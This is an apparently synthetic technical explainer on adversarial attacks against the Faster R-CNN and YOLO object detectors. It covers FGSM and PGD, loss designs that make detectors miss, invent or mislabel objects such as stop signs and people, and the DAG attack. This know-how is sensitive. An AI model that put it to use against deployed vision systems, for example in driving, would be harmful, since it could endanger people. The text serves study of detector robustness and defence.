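# Generating adversarial examples for YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors: the basic algorithms and their limits

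## How Faster R-CNN and YOLO find objects, and what an adversarial example is

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. From 2017 on, they extended the methods to detectors, which can fail in more ways. A detector can miss a car, label it a boat, or report a car that is not there.

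Much of this work targets two families of detector. Faster R-CNN, published in 2015, works in two stages: one network proposes regions that may contain an object, and another labels them. YOLO ("you only look once") does both jobs in a single pass, and many attack papers use YOLOv3, from 2018. Both detectors compute scores for thousands of candidate boxes across the image and then discard all but a handful, and attacks work by changing those scores.

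### One image through Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first rescales an image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. A photograph of a street with one car and one stop sign might become 1000 by 600 pixels. The backbone, a convolutional network pretrained to classify images, then turns the rescaled photograph into a grid of feature vectors. With VGG-16 as the backbone, one step on this grid corresponds to 16 pixels, so the grid has roughly 60 by 40 positions.

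The region proposal network (RPN) slides over this grid. At each position it takes in a window of 3 by 3 feature vectors, condenses them into 512 numbers and passes these to two output layers. One gives objectness, the probability that a box contains any object at all. The other gives the box's place and size. Both work relative to anchors, which are reference boxes of fixed shape centred on the position. Ren and colleagues use nine: areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels, each in the proportions 1:1, 1:2 and 2:1. That makes 60 × 40 × 9 = 21,600 anchors for the street. The RPN does not output a box's coordinates directly. It outputs offsets from the anchor, for the horizontal centre and the width

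t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a,  t_w = log(w / w_a),

where x and w belong to the predicted box and x_a and w_a to the anchor; the vertical centre and the height work the same way. An anchor 128 pixels wide with t_w = 0.5 yields a box 128 × e^0.5 ≈ 211 pixels wide.

Neighbouring anchors produce nearly identical boxes, so the detector needs a measure of overlap to remove duplicates. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the area they cover together. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this on the remaining boxes. Suppose three boxes of 100 by 100 pixels lie on the car. A has a score of 0.9, B has a score of 0.8 and lies 10 pixels to the right of A, and C has a score of 0.6 and lies 50 pixels to the right of A. A and B share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000,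 so their IoU is 0.82. A and C share 5,000 and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. At a threshold of 0.7, NMS deletes B and keeps A and C.

Ren and colleagues apply NMS to the RPN's output at that threshold, which leaves about 2,000 proposals per image. At test time they pass on only the 300 with the highest objectness. In one experiment they kept the second stage fixed and varied the proposals they fed it. The top 300 gave an accuracy of 56.8% (in mAP, defined below), and the top 100 still gave 55.1%. When they ignored objectness and drew 100 proposals at random, accuracy fell to 44.6%. With 1,000 random proposals it rose to 55.8%, so objectness matters most when few proposals are kept.

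The second stage comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), an earlier detector that labels proposals from an outside source. Proposals vary in size, but the layers that label them need an input of fixed size. Region of interest pooling solves this by laying a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the part of the feature map that the proposal covers and keeping the largest value in each cell, separately for every feature channel. For example, a proposal of 336 by 224 pixels covers 21 by 14 feature map positions, so each cell holds 3 by 2 values. Fully connected layers then produce K + 1 class probabilities that sum to one, for K classes plus "background", and a refined box for each of the K classes. On the PASCAL VOC benchmark, which has 20 classes, that means 21 probabilities and 80 box numbers per proposal. A confidence threshold then removes the weak boxes, and a second round of NMS, run class by class,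 removes the duplicates. Ideally, the list for the street now holds one car and one stop sign.

An attacker needs to know how the output changes with the pixels, which means computing derivatives backwards through the whole detector. The derivatives reach the pixels, but some are lost on the way. The pooling step passes a derivative back only to the feature that supplied the maximum. The faster of Ren and colleagues' training procedures also treats the proposal coordinates as fixed during the backward pass, although they too depend on the image.

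### The same image through YOLOv3

Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, do without proposals. Their backbone, Darknet-53, feeds three output grids of different fineness, and every cell of every grid predicts three boxes directly. Scaled to 416 by 416 pixels, a common input size, the street gives grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells, as *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the family, sets out. The number of candidate boxes follows:

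(13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = (169 + 676 + 2,704) × 3 = 10,647.

Each candidate consists of 85 numbers when the model is trained on COCO, a photograph collection with 80 object classes: four box offsets, one objectness score and 80 class scores. The offsets again refer to anchors, which Redmon and Farhadi call priors. They obtained nine of them by clustering the box shapes in COCO, from 10 by 13 pixels up to 373 by 326, and gave three to each grid. For a cell at offset (c_x, c_y) from the top left corner and a prior of width p_w and height p_h, the predicted box has

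centre = (c_x + σ(t_x), c_y + σ(t_y)), counted in cells,
width = p_w · exp(t_w) and height = p_h · exp(t_h), counted in pixels.

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the centre of a box stays inside its cell. For example, if all four outputs are zero for the middle cell of the coarsest grid, where c_x = c_y = 6, the centre lies 6.5 cells from the left and top edges of the image. Each cell spans 32 pixels, so the centre is at pixel (208, 208), the middle of the image. The box has the same size as its prior, for instance 116 by 90 pixels.

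YOLOv3 also computes its class scores differently. Faster R-CNN's class probabilities must sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall. YOLOv3 gives each class an independent yes-or-no score, so one box can be both "woman" and "person", labels that overlap in some datasets. As in Faster R-CNN, a confidence threshold and NMS then reduce YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates to the final few. The difference that matters for attacks is that YOLOv3 has no separate first stage before classification. Every candidate has a full set of class scores from the start, and a change in any of them can directly affect the output.

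### What the training loss trains

Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write the loss of both detectors as one sum,

L = L_obj + L_bbox + L_class,

with one term for objectness, one for localization (where the box is) and one for classification. The terms act on different parts of the two designs.

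| Term | In Faster R-CNN it trains | In YOLOv3 it trains |
|---|---|---|
| L_obj | the RPN's object-or-background score | the objectness score of each candidate box |
| L_bbox | the RPN's offsets and the second stage's refined boxes | the four offsets of boxes matched to an object |
| L_class | the second stage's K + 1 class probabilities | the class scores of boxes matched to an object |

All three loss terms also shape the backbone, which the rest of the detector shares. Writing the loss as a single sum is a simplification for Faster R-CNN, because each of its two stages has its own two-part loss. The RPN's loss combines a log loss for object against background with a box loss. Ren and colleagues weight the two about equally, but the exact balance hardly matters, since accuracy on PASCAL VOC stayed between 67.2% and 69.9% across weights from 0.1 to 100. In the second stage, Girshick adds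 −log p_u, where p_u is the probability of the true class u, to a box loss that applies only when u is not background. Because the second stage includes a background class, Faster R-CNN decides twice whether an object is present, once in each stage, and it can miss the object at either one.

A matching rule determines which loss terms apply to each candidate. In the RPN, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that box better. It counts as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3, and the loss excludes anchors in between. Each training step uses a sample of 256 anchors, at most half of them objects. YOLOv3 matches each object to only the prior that overlaps it best and ignores other priors whose overlap exceeds 0.5. The remaining priors receive only the objectness loss. For the street with its two objects, all three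 terms apply to two candidates, and only L_obj applies to almost all of the other 10,645. This makes objectness the obvious target for an attack on YOLOv3, though not on every later version.

### Average precision

The usual accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box is above some threshold, often 0.5. For each class, we rank all the boxes in the test set by score and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Chow and colleagues define average precision (AP) as the mean of the precision at equally spaced levels of recall. By convention, the precision at a given recall is the highest the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one.

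Suppose a test set contains two cars, and the detector returns three car boxes: a correct one with score 0.9, a wrong one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.7. Precision is 1 when the detector has found the first car (recall 0.5) and 2/3 when it has found both (recall 1). Of the ten recall levels from 0.1 to 1, the first five have precision 1 and the last five have 2/3. The average of these precisions is the AP, 0.83. If the AP for stop signs is 0.5, the mAP over the two classes is 0.67. If an attack removes the third car box, the detector finds only one of the two cars, and the AP for cars falls to 0.5.

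An mAP score is hard to interpret without its IoU threshold. YOLOv3 scores 57.9 on COCO at a threshold of 0.5, but 33.0 on COCO's own measure, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi questioned the stricter measure, citing a finding that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. They also pointed out that mAP depends only on the rank order of the boxes within each class, a limitation that matters when measuring attacks.

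### YOLO since 2018

Current YOLO models differ from YOLOv3 in ways that affect which attacks apply. The first change was to drop anchors, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists YOLOv8, from the software company Ultralytics, among the detectors that did so. Without anchors, each grid cell predicts one box instead of three, so the three grids for a 416 by 416 input produce 3,549 candidate boxes.

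Some YOLO versions have also dropped the separate objectness score. *YOLO26* (2026), an independent analysis of the newer model of that name, lists the loss for YOLOv10 (2024) as binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no scores, plus two box terms, with no objectness term. The class scores then also determine whether a box contains an object, and a box counts as empty if every class scores low. Attacks on such models have to change the class scores.

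The step that removes duplicates, NMS, has also changed, though less widely. YOLOv10 trains two output branches side by side. One matches many candidates to each object, as older detectors do, while the other matches exactly one and so learns to give a single high score per object. Only the one-to-one branch runs at test time, so NMS is not needed. YOLO26 follows the same plan and keeps the one-to-many branch as an option. *YOLO26* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, calls YOLO26 the first YOLO release without NMS, which overlooks YOLOv10. It also notes that YOLOv13 still depends on NMS, and Jocher and colleagues say the same of most YOLO detectors in 2026, so attacks on NMS still have detectors to target. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the company's detectors, names a successor to YOLO26, YOLO27, in its subtitle.

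On COCO's averaged measure, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5, well above YOLOv3's 33.0. Most published attack results are for older, weaker detectors.

### Adversarial examples for a classifier

The mathematics of attacks on detectors comes almost unchanged from attacks on classifiers. Let x be an image that a classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image x′, very close to x, that the same classifier assigns to another class. The difference x′ − x is called the perturbation.

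Finding one amounts to running training the wrong way round. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights so that the loss falls; an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image so that the loss rises. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

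Here J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss grows as that value increases. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by exactly ε. In practice, the attacker then clips the result to the valid range, 0 to 255 for ordinary images, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. To steer the classifier towards a chosen wrong label l′, the attacker replaces y with l′ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this variant.

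Why should such small steps do any harm? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with the simplest possible model, a linear score w·x, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from giving each entry the sign of its weight, η_i = ε · sign(w_i), and then

w·η = Σ w_i · ε · sign(w_i) = ε · Σ |w_i|.

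Every pixel change moves the score in the same direction. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the total change in the score is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values. For weights of size 0.001 and ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the score moves by about 16.3. Random noise of the same strength, with each sign chosen by coin toss, would typically move it by about 0.02, because its contributions mostly cancel.

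Against a linear model, the attack is the strongest possible within its limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised that rate to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, which is a type of deep network, did little better, misclassifying 89.4% of perturbed digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a photograph of a panda, changing each value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made the classifier GoogLeNet label the panda a gibbon.

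It is less certain that the linear argument explains those deep-network results. The argument assumes that a network behaves like a linear function around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by computing where networks switch from one linear piece to another. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that networks switch pieces more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The argument is therefore exact for a linear score but at best a rough guide for a deep network, although the method still works on deep networks.

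### Small steps within a budget

If the loss surface bends, one large step can overshoot, and several small ones do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. Each step has the form

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the allowed set. When the limit is ε per pixel value, projecting means clipping each value to within ε of its original. A value that starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, can climb to 108 in four steps; a fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. One step with α = ε, starting from the clean image, is the fast gradient sign method again.

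Mądry and colleagues usually start from a random point inside the allowed set. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few test images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations but with similar final losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their experiments cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. PGD nevertheless became the standard test for defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way.

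The limit ε is the perturbation budget. An attack result can be interpreted only alongside its budget, because an attacker with a large enough budget could paint over the object. The budget most often caps the change to each pixel value, but Chow and colleagues also mention limiting the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation or the number of pixels it changes.

Both methods require the gradient, and therefore the model's weights. An attack with access to the weights is a white-box attack, and one without it is a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can query the model and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the victim, the model under attack. Black-box attacks are weaker as a result. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attack, and it kept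 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against black-box ones.

### Three aims against a detector

An attacker can only change the label a classifier gives, but with a detector the attacker can also change which objects it reports. Chow and colleagues distinguish three specific aims. In a vanishing attack, the detector misses objects it found in the clean image. In a fabrication attack, it reports objects that do not exist, often in large numbers. In a mislabelling attack, the boxes stay in place but the labels change. In one of their examples, a stop sign is labelled as an umbrella, while the person next to it keeps the right label. They also describe untargeted attacks, in which any error counts as a success.

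To make the car in the street disappear from YOLOv3's output, a perturbation has to push the confidence of every candidate box that covers the car below the threshold, including near-copies that NMS would otherwise have deleted. To fabricate a car, it only has to raise one of the 10,647 candidates above the threshold.

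## What changes when an attack on a classifier is aimed at a detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attack on it has one loss to raise. A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes, and the attacker has to combine those scores into a single number before running PGD. Attacks on detectors differ mainly in how they combine the scores.

### The general recipe

The attacker first picks a set B of candidate boxes, for instance every box that covers a certain stop sign. For each box i in B, the attacker then picks a term ℓ_i to lower, such as its objectness or its score for "stop sign". Finally, the attacker combines the terms, usually by adding them up or by taking the largest:

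L_sum(x) = Σ_{i∈B} ℓ_i(x)  or  L_max(x) = max_{i∈B} ℓ_i(x).

From there PGD runs as it does on a classifier, with a minus sign because this loss has to fall:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t − α · sign(∇ₓ L(x^t)) ).

To fabricate or mislabel objects, the attacker chooses loss terms that decrease as the wrong scores increase. Some attacks average these terms over the boxes instead of summing them. For a fixed set of boxes, this makes no difference to PGD, because dividing the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any derivative.

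*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats classification as the special case in which B has one element, the whole image. For Faster R-CNN, it sums the gap between each proposal's score for its correct class and its score for a chosen wrong one over a set of proposals. *Daedalus* (2019) averages over the candidates, out of YOLOv3's 10,647, that the detector assigns to a class under attack. Nearly every attack in the later sections is defined by choices like these, though some replace PGD with another optimizer. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses Adam, a standard method for training networks, to compute a patch, a small region whose pixels the attacker may set freely.

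Which score to lower depends on the detector. For YOLOv10, which has no objectness score, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) lowers the class scores of both output branches. For Faster R-CNN, the evidence conflicts. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that lowering objectness has almost no effect on Faster R-CNN, and attacks class scores instead. But Wu and colleagues lowered only the RPN's objectness, and their patch cut the average precision for people from 82.2% to 23.5% on one version of Faster R-CNN. A plain grey patch cut it to 50.0%, so covering people up accounts for only part of the drop.

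Patch size may explain the disagreement. The RPN passes on its highest-ranked proposals, so lowering objectness helps the attack only if the good proposals drop out of that group. Wu and colleagues' patches have roughly the proportions of a person's trunk, whereas Zhu and colleagues looked for the smallest patch that works. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) avoids the question by lowering the outputs of both stages at once. Its attack reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision from 1.0 to 0.21 on infrared images.

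### One stop sign, three candidate boxes

Suppose three heavily overlapping candidates cover one stop sign, with scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two, so the detector reports the sign at 0.92. Someone used to attacking classifiers would naturally target that score, but if the attack lowers only that one, to 0.10, NMS keeps the second candidate and the detector still reports the sign, at 0.88. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason detectors are hard to fool.

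The maximum loss starts at 0.92 and depends only on the first candidate. Once that score drops below 0.88, the loss depends on the second instead. Suppose each step lowers every score it targets by 0.1 and doesn't change the others. Bringing all three scores below 0.5 then takes 11 steps with the maximum loss: five for the first candidate, four for the second and two for the third. The summed loss starts at 0.92 + 0.88 + 0.61 = 2.41 and takes only five steps, because each step targets all three candidates.

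The gap is probably smaller in a real detector. Neighbouring boxes depend on nearly the same pixels, and Xie and colleagues expect an error on one box to spread to the boxes around it. A step against the first candidate should therefore usually lower the second candidate's score too. The maximum also has an advantage over the sum as a measure of progress, because the sign has disappeared from the output once the maximum is below 0.5. A sum of 1.20 could come from three scores of 0.40, which produce no detection, or from scores of 0.90, 0.15 and 0.15, which produce a confident one.

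A plain sum of scores has a less obvious flaw. YOLOv3 computes each score as σ(z) from a raw score z. At a score of s, the slope of σ is s(1 − s), which is 0.07 for s = 0.92 but 0.24 for s = 0.61. The gradient of the sum therefore pushes hardest on the weakest of the three candidates. Wu and colleagues work with raw scores instead and lower

Σ max(z_i + 1, 0)².

The square gives the most weight to the highest scores. A candidate whose raw score is below −1 (s = 0.27) drops out of the loss, so the attack does not try to lower the scores of boxes that the detector will discard anyway. The three candidates have raw scores of 2.44, 1.99 and 0.45, and the table gives each one's share of the total push on the raw scores.

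| Candidate's score | Maximum | Sum of scores | Sum of squared raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 100% | 18% | 44% |
| 0.88 | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.61 | 0% | 57% | 18% |

Published comparisons do not settle whether the sum or the maximum works better. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, report that an early patch attack tried three losses, that minimizing the maximum objectness worked best, and that many later attacks adopted it. However, the three losses they list differed in whether they lowered objectness, the class score or the product of the two, so the result favours objectness but is not evidence for the maximum over the sum.

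Zhu and colleagues object to using only the highest score because the top-scoring box keeps changing during the attack. This slows the optimization and worsens the patch positions that their method finds. They also object to summing the scores of all detected boxes equally, since most of those boxes fit the object poorly. They therefore multiply each box's class score by its IoU with the object's box before summing, so the score of a box with an IoU of 0.9 gets twice the weight of one with 0.45.

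Cao and colleagues use IoU for a different reason. When an attack lowers only scores, a box that fits the object loosely can survive NMS with a moderate score, and the object stays detected. When they tried lowering only IoU, it fell to about 0.6, but the attack failed on every image. Their final loss combines scores and IoU, and they apply it to the boxes with the highest scores.

### Moving boxes, filters and a shared budget

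In Faster R-CNN, the set B depends on the image. An attacker can compute a perturbation that mislabels all 300 proposals for the clean street photograph, but the RPN then produces a different set of proposals for the perturbed photograph, and the second stage may label those correctly. Xie and colleagues solved this problem by attacking a much denser set of proposals. YOLOv3 has the same 10,647 candidates for every image, so a perturbation cannot add new ones, but it can still shift their boxes on or off an object.

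The final filters cause a different problem because small changes to the image usually leave the number of reported boxes unchanged. For example, if a score falls from 0.92 to 0.91, the box can still pass the threshold and survive NMS. The number of boxes changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Attackers therefore compute the loss from scores, which change smoothly, and usually use the candidates before filtering.

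*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) uses the mean objectness of the boxes that remain after NMS as its loss. This is possible because the remaining scores still have gradients, but the boxes that NMS deleted contribute nothing. In the stop sign example, only the box at 0.92 remains, so this loss is the same as the maximum loss.

Filtering scores too strictly can stop an attack entirely. Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, sum only the class scores above a cut-off. On SSD300, a single-stage detector with generally lower scores, a cut-off of 0.5 often left no scores, which made the gradient zero, so they used 0.1. For Faster R-CNN they kept 0.5 but turned off the detector's own filtering while computing the perturbation.

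All candidates also share one perturbation and one budget. Suppose that raising a certain pixel by one unit lowers the first candidate's score by 0.003 and raises the second's by 0.002. An attack that uses the summed loss will raise the pixel, even though this increases the second candidate's score. Attacks on classifiers involve such trade-offs between classes, but attacks on detectors also involve them between thousands of boxes. Cilloni and colleagues argue that gradients from so many outputs can cancel out.

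Background boxes make this worse. If YOLOv3's other 10,644 candidates each score 0.001, their weights in a plain sum of scores add up to 10.6, against 0.42 for the three candidates on the sign. Most of them depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, so they do not simply override the candidates on the sign, but the attack uses part of its budget on boxes that the detector would never report. Cilloni and colleagues found an extreme case in RetinaNet, another single-stage detector. It produces about 8 million class scores per image, and for one COCO photograph 99.98% of them were at or below 0.05, leaving about 1,600 that could matter.

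Their selective sum reduced mAP on PASCAL VOC far more than plain PGD did. PGD reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 77.8% to 38.8%, while the selective sum reduced it to 5.6%. For SSD300, PGD reduced it from 68.6% to 53.1%, and the selective sum reduced it to 4.8%. Selecting boxes saved little time, with five steps taking between 672 and 691 milliseconds instead of 705.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the selection. The selective attack lowers class scores directly instead of using the training loss, so the two attacks may differ in their loss as well as their boxes. Chow and colleagues followed the gradient of the full training loss for ten steps, without selection, and brought another Faster R-CNN from 67.37% down to 2.64%. Plain PGD may simply have been weak in Cilloni and colleagues' set-up.

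Pixels next to the stop sign, or even further away, can affect its score because a convolutional network computes the features for a box from a region that can extend well beyond the box. This gives the attacker more pixels to choose from, and both *CBA* (2023), an attack on detectors for aerial images, and *Attack Anything* (2024) perturb the background. It also makes it harder to attack one object without affecting others. A perturbation that hides the sign may change the score of the car beside it, so an attack meant to leave the car's detection unchanged needs a term for the car in its loss.

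### Patches made for classifiers, tried on detectors

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested whether a perturbation computed on a classifier does little harm to detectors, as the differences between the two would suggest. They used ten patches from a collection by Pintor and colleagues (2023), who had optimized them only against image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). Kumar and Agarwal placed the patches on COCO validation images and measured the mAP of five detectors, first with the patches alone and then with natural noise added. They do not state the IoU threshold.

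| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

The patches alone lowered every detector's mAP by 3.0 to 4.4 points, or 8% to 9% of its clean score. On the three classifiers they were made for, the same patches cut accuracy by 46 to 56 points. The gap is too wide to be explained only by the difference between accuracy and mAP.

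Adding noise increases the losses to between 16 and 21 points. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classification to detection. Their experiment cannot support this, because they never measured the effect of noise alone. Noise degrades detectors even without a patch, and it could account for nearly all of the additional loss. Their dataset included noisy images without patches, but they used these only to test methods for spotting patches.

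The smaller loss from patches alone is uncertain too, since the test has no control patch and any patch hides part of the image. In Wu and colleagues' test on people, the plain grey patch accounts for 32 of the 59 points that Faster R-CNN lost to the optimized one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several unoptimized patches on COCO, and Faster R-CNN's score differed by about 7 points between white patches (45.61%) and random noise (52.53%). The set-ups differ, but covering part of an image can easily cause a drop of 3 or 4 points.

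Perturbations spread thinly over the whole image do not hide any part of it. Xie and colleagues used one to reduce the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 69.14% to 5.92%. When they randomly permuted the same perturbation, the detector scored 68.68%, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes and not from their size.

### What carries over from classifiers

Chow and colleagues claimed in 2020 that attack techniques for image classifiers "are not applicable" to detectors, because a detector locates and labels many objects at once. The claim is roughly right but too strong for adversarial images already made on a classifier. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) reports that such images had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The paper attributes this to detectors cropping each object out of the image before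 classifying it. That explanation fits Faster R-CNN poorly, because Faster R-CNN crops the feature map.

*Demiguise Attack* (2021) had more success. Its perturbations, computed on four classifiers, caused some failures in both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Images made on the ResNet-50 classifier fooled the detectors less often than images made on the other three, even though the Faster R-CNN tested also had a ResNet-50 backbone.

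As a claim about the method, this is wrong, because Chow and colleagues' own attack is PGD with a detection loss in place of the classification loss. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) describes the move from classifiers to detectors as the same replacement.

An attack on a detector can use the same optimizer as an attack on a classifier, but it needs a different loss. A classifier's loss compares one prediction with one label. Applied to the stop sign's reported box, it would lower the 0.92 score but not the 0.88. A detector's training loss covers all the boxes, but it has several terms, and a perturbation that increases one does not necessarily increase the others. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) argues that a perturbation computed from the classification loss alone, or from the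 localization loss alone, is unlikely to damage both classification and localization, and proposes using the objectness loss instead.

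## Attacks built for Faster R-CNN: labels, proposals and features

Three early attacks apply the general recipe to different parts of Faster R-CNN. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG, 2017) changes the labels that the second stage gives to proposals. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP, 2018) damages the proposals before they reach the second stage. Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA, 2018) also disturbs the backbone's features, and trains a network to produce perturbations instead of computing each one from scratch. All three rely on the RPN, which YOLO does not have.

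### DAG: a wrong label for each proposal

Xie and colleagues start from an image X and proposals t_1 to t_N. Each proposal has a correct label l_n, and DAG assigns it a wrong one, l′_n. To choose the wrong labels, DAG randomly permutes the classes for each image so that every class maps to a different one. If "car" maps to "sheep", every car proposal in that image gets "sheep" as its wrong label. DAG does not attack background proposals, but the permutation as defined includes the background class, so in each image one object class has "background" as its wrong label. For objects of that class, the attack is a vanishing attack.

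The loss adds up the gaps between correct and wrong scores:

L = Σ_n [ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) − f_{l′_n}(X, t_n) ].

Here f_c(X, t_n) is the second stage's raw score for class c on proposal t_n, before the detector converts scores into probabilities.

DAG then repeats four steps:

1. Score all the proposals on the current image and keep those whose highest score still belongs to the correct class. This is the active set.
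2. Add up the gradients over the active set: r = Σ [ ∇f_{l′_n} − ∇f_{l_n} ].
3. Rescale r so that its largest entry has size γ = 0.5, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255: r′ = γ · r / max|r|.
4. Add r′ to the image.

The loop stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations. DAG then clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255, which made little difference in Xie and colleagues' tests.

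The active set saves computation, because most proposals drop out early and need no further gradients. It also lets a proposal drop out with a different wrong label from the one the loss pushes it toward. Suppose a car proposal has raw scores of 5.0 for "car", 4.0 for "bus" and 0 for "sheep", the wrong label DAG assigned to it. If each iteration lowers "car" by 0.3, raises "sheep" by 0.3 and leaves "bus" unchanged, then after four iterations "car" is at 3.8 and "sheep" at 1.2. "Bus" now has the highest score, so the proposal leaves the active set. "Sheep" would have needed 14 iterations to overtake "bus". DAG checks all proposals again at every iteration, so the proposal returns to the set if a later step pushes "car" back to the top.

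This may be why later papers classify DAG differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a targeted mislabelling attack, while Chow and colleagues call it untargeted. The loss has a target for each proposal, but any error satisfies the stopping rule. Objects can also vanish, since several classes may end up with similar scores, all below the confidence threshold. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) shows five images perturbed with DAG. Faster R-CNN detected nothing in two and gave wrong labels in the other three.

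Unlike a PGD step, DAG's step keeps the proportions of the gradient. For gradient entries of 4, −2 and 0.1, DAG's step is 0.5, −0.25 and 0.0125, while a sign step of the same size would be 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. DAG therefore barely changes pixels that have little effect on the scores.

DAG has no perturbation budget, so only the number of iterations limits the total change to a pixel, and 150 steps of 0.5 could add up to 75 levels out of 255. In practice DAG stops much sooner, after an average of 41.42 iterations on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone and 47.05 on one with ZF, a smaller network. Fewer than 1% of images still had active proposals at the limit. On average, then, no pixel value can have moved by more than about 21 levels on the first detector or 24 on the second.

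Most pixels changed far less. Xie and colleagues measured the root mean square change per pixel, taking the three colour channels together, as 0.0015 for the VGG-16 detector and 0.0024 for the ZF detector on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.4 and 0.6 levels out of 255. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers and would round most changes of that size to zero, so the attack's strength could depend on whether the tester saves the image before running the detector.

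The averages also hide large differences between images. Wei and colleagues found that DAG needed one iteration for a picture of a cat, with no visible change, but 81 for a motorbike, where the perturbation was obvious.

### Why DAG attacks 3,000 proposals

DAG only guarantees errors on the proposals it was given, but the RPN generates new ones for the perturbed image. To cover these too, Xie and colleagues raised the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Faster R-CNN normally passes on only 300 proposals at test time, so they presumably had to lift that limit as well.

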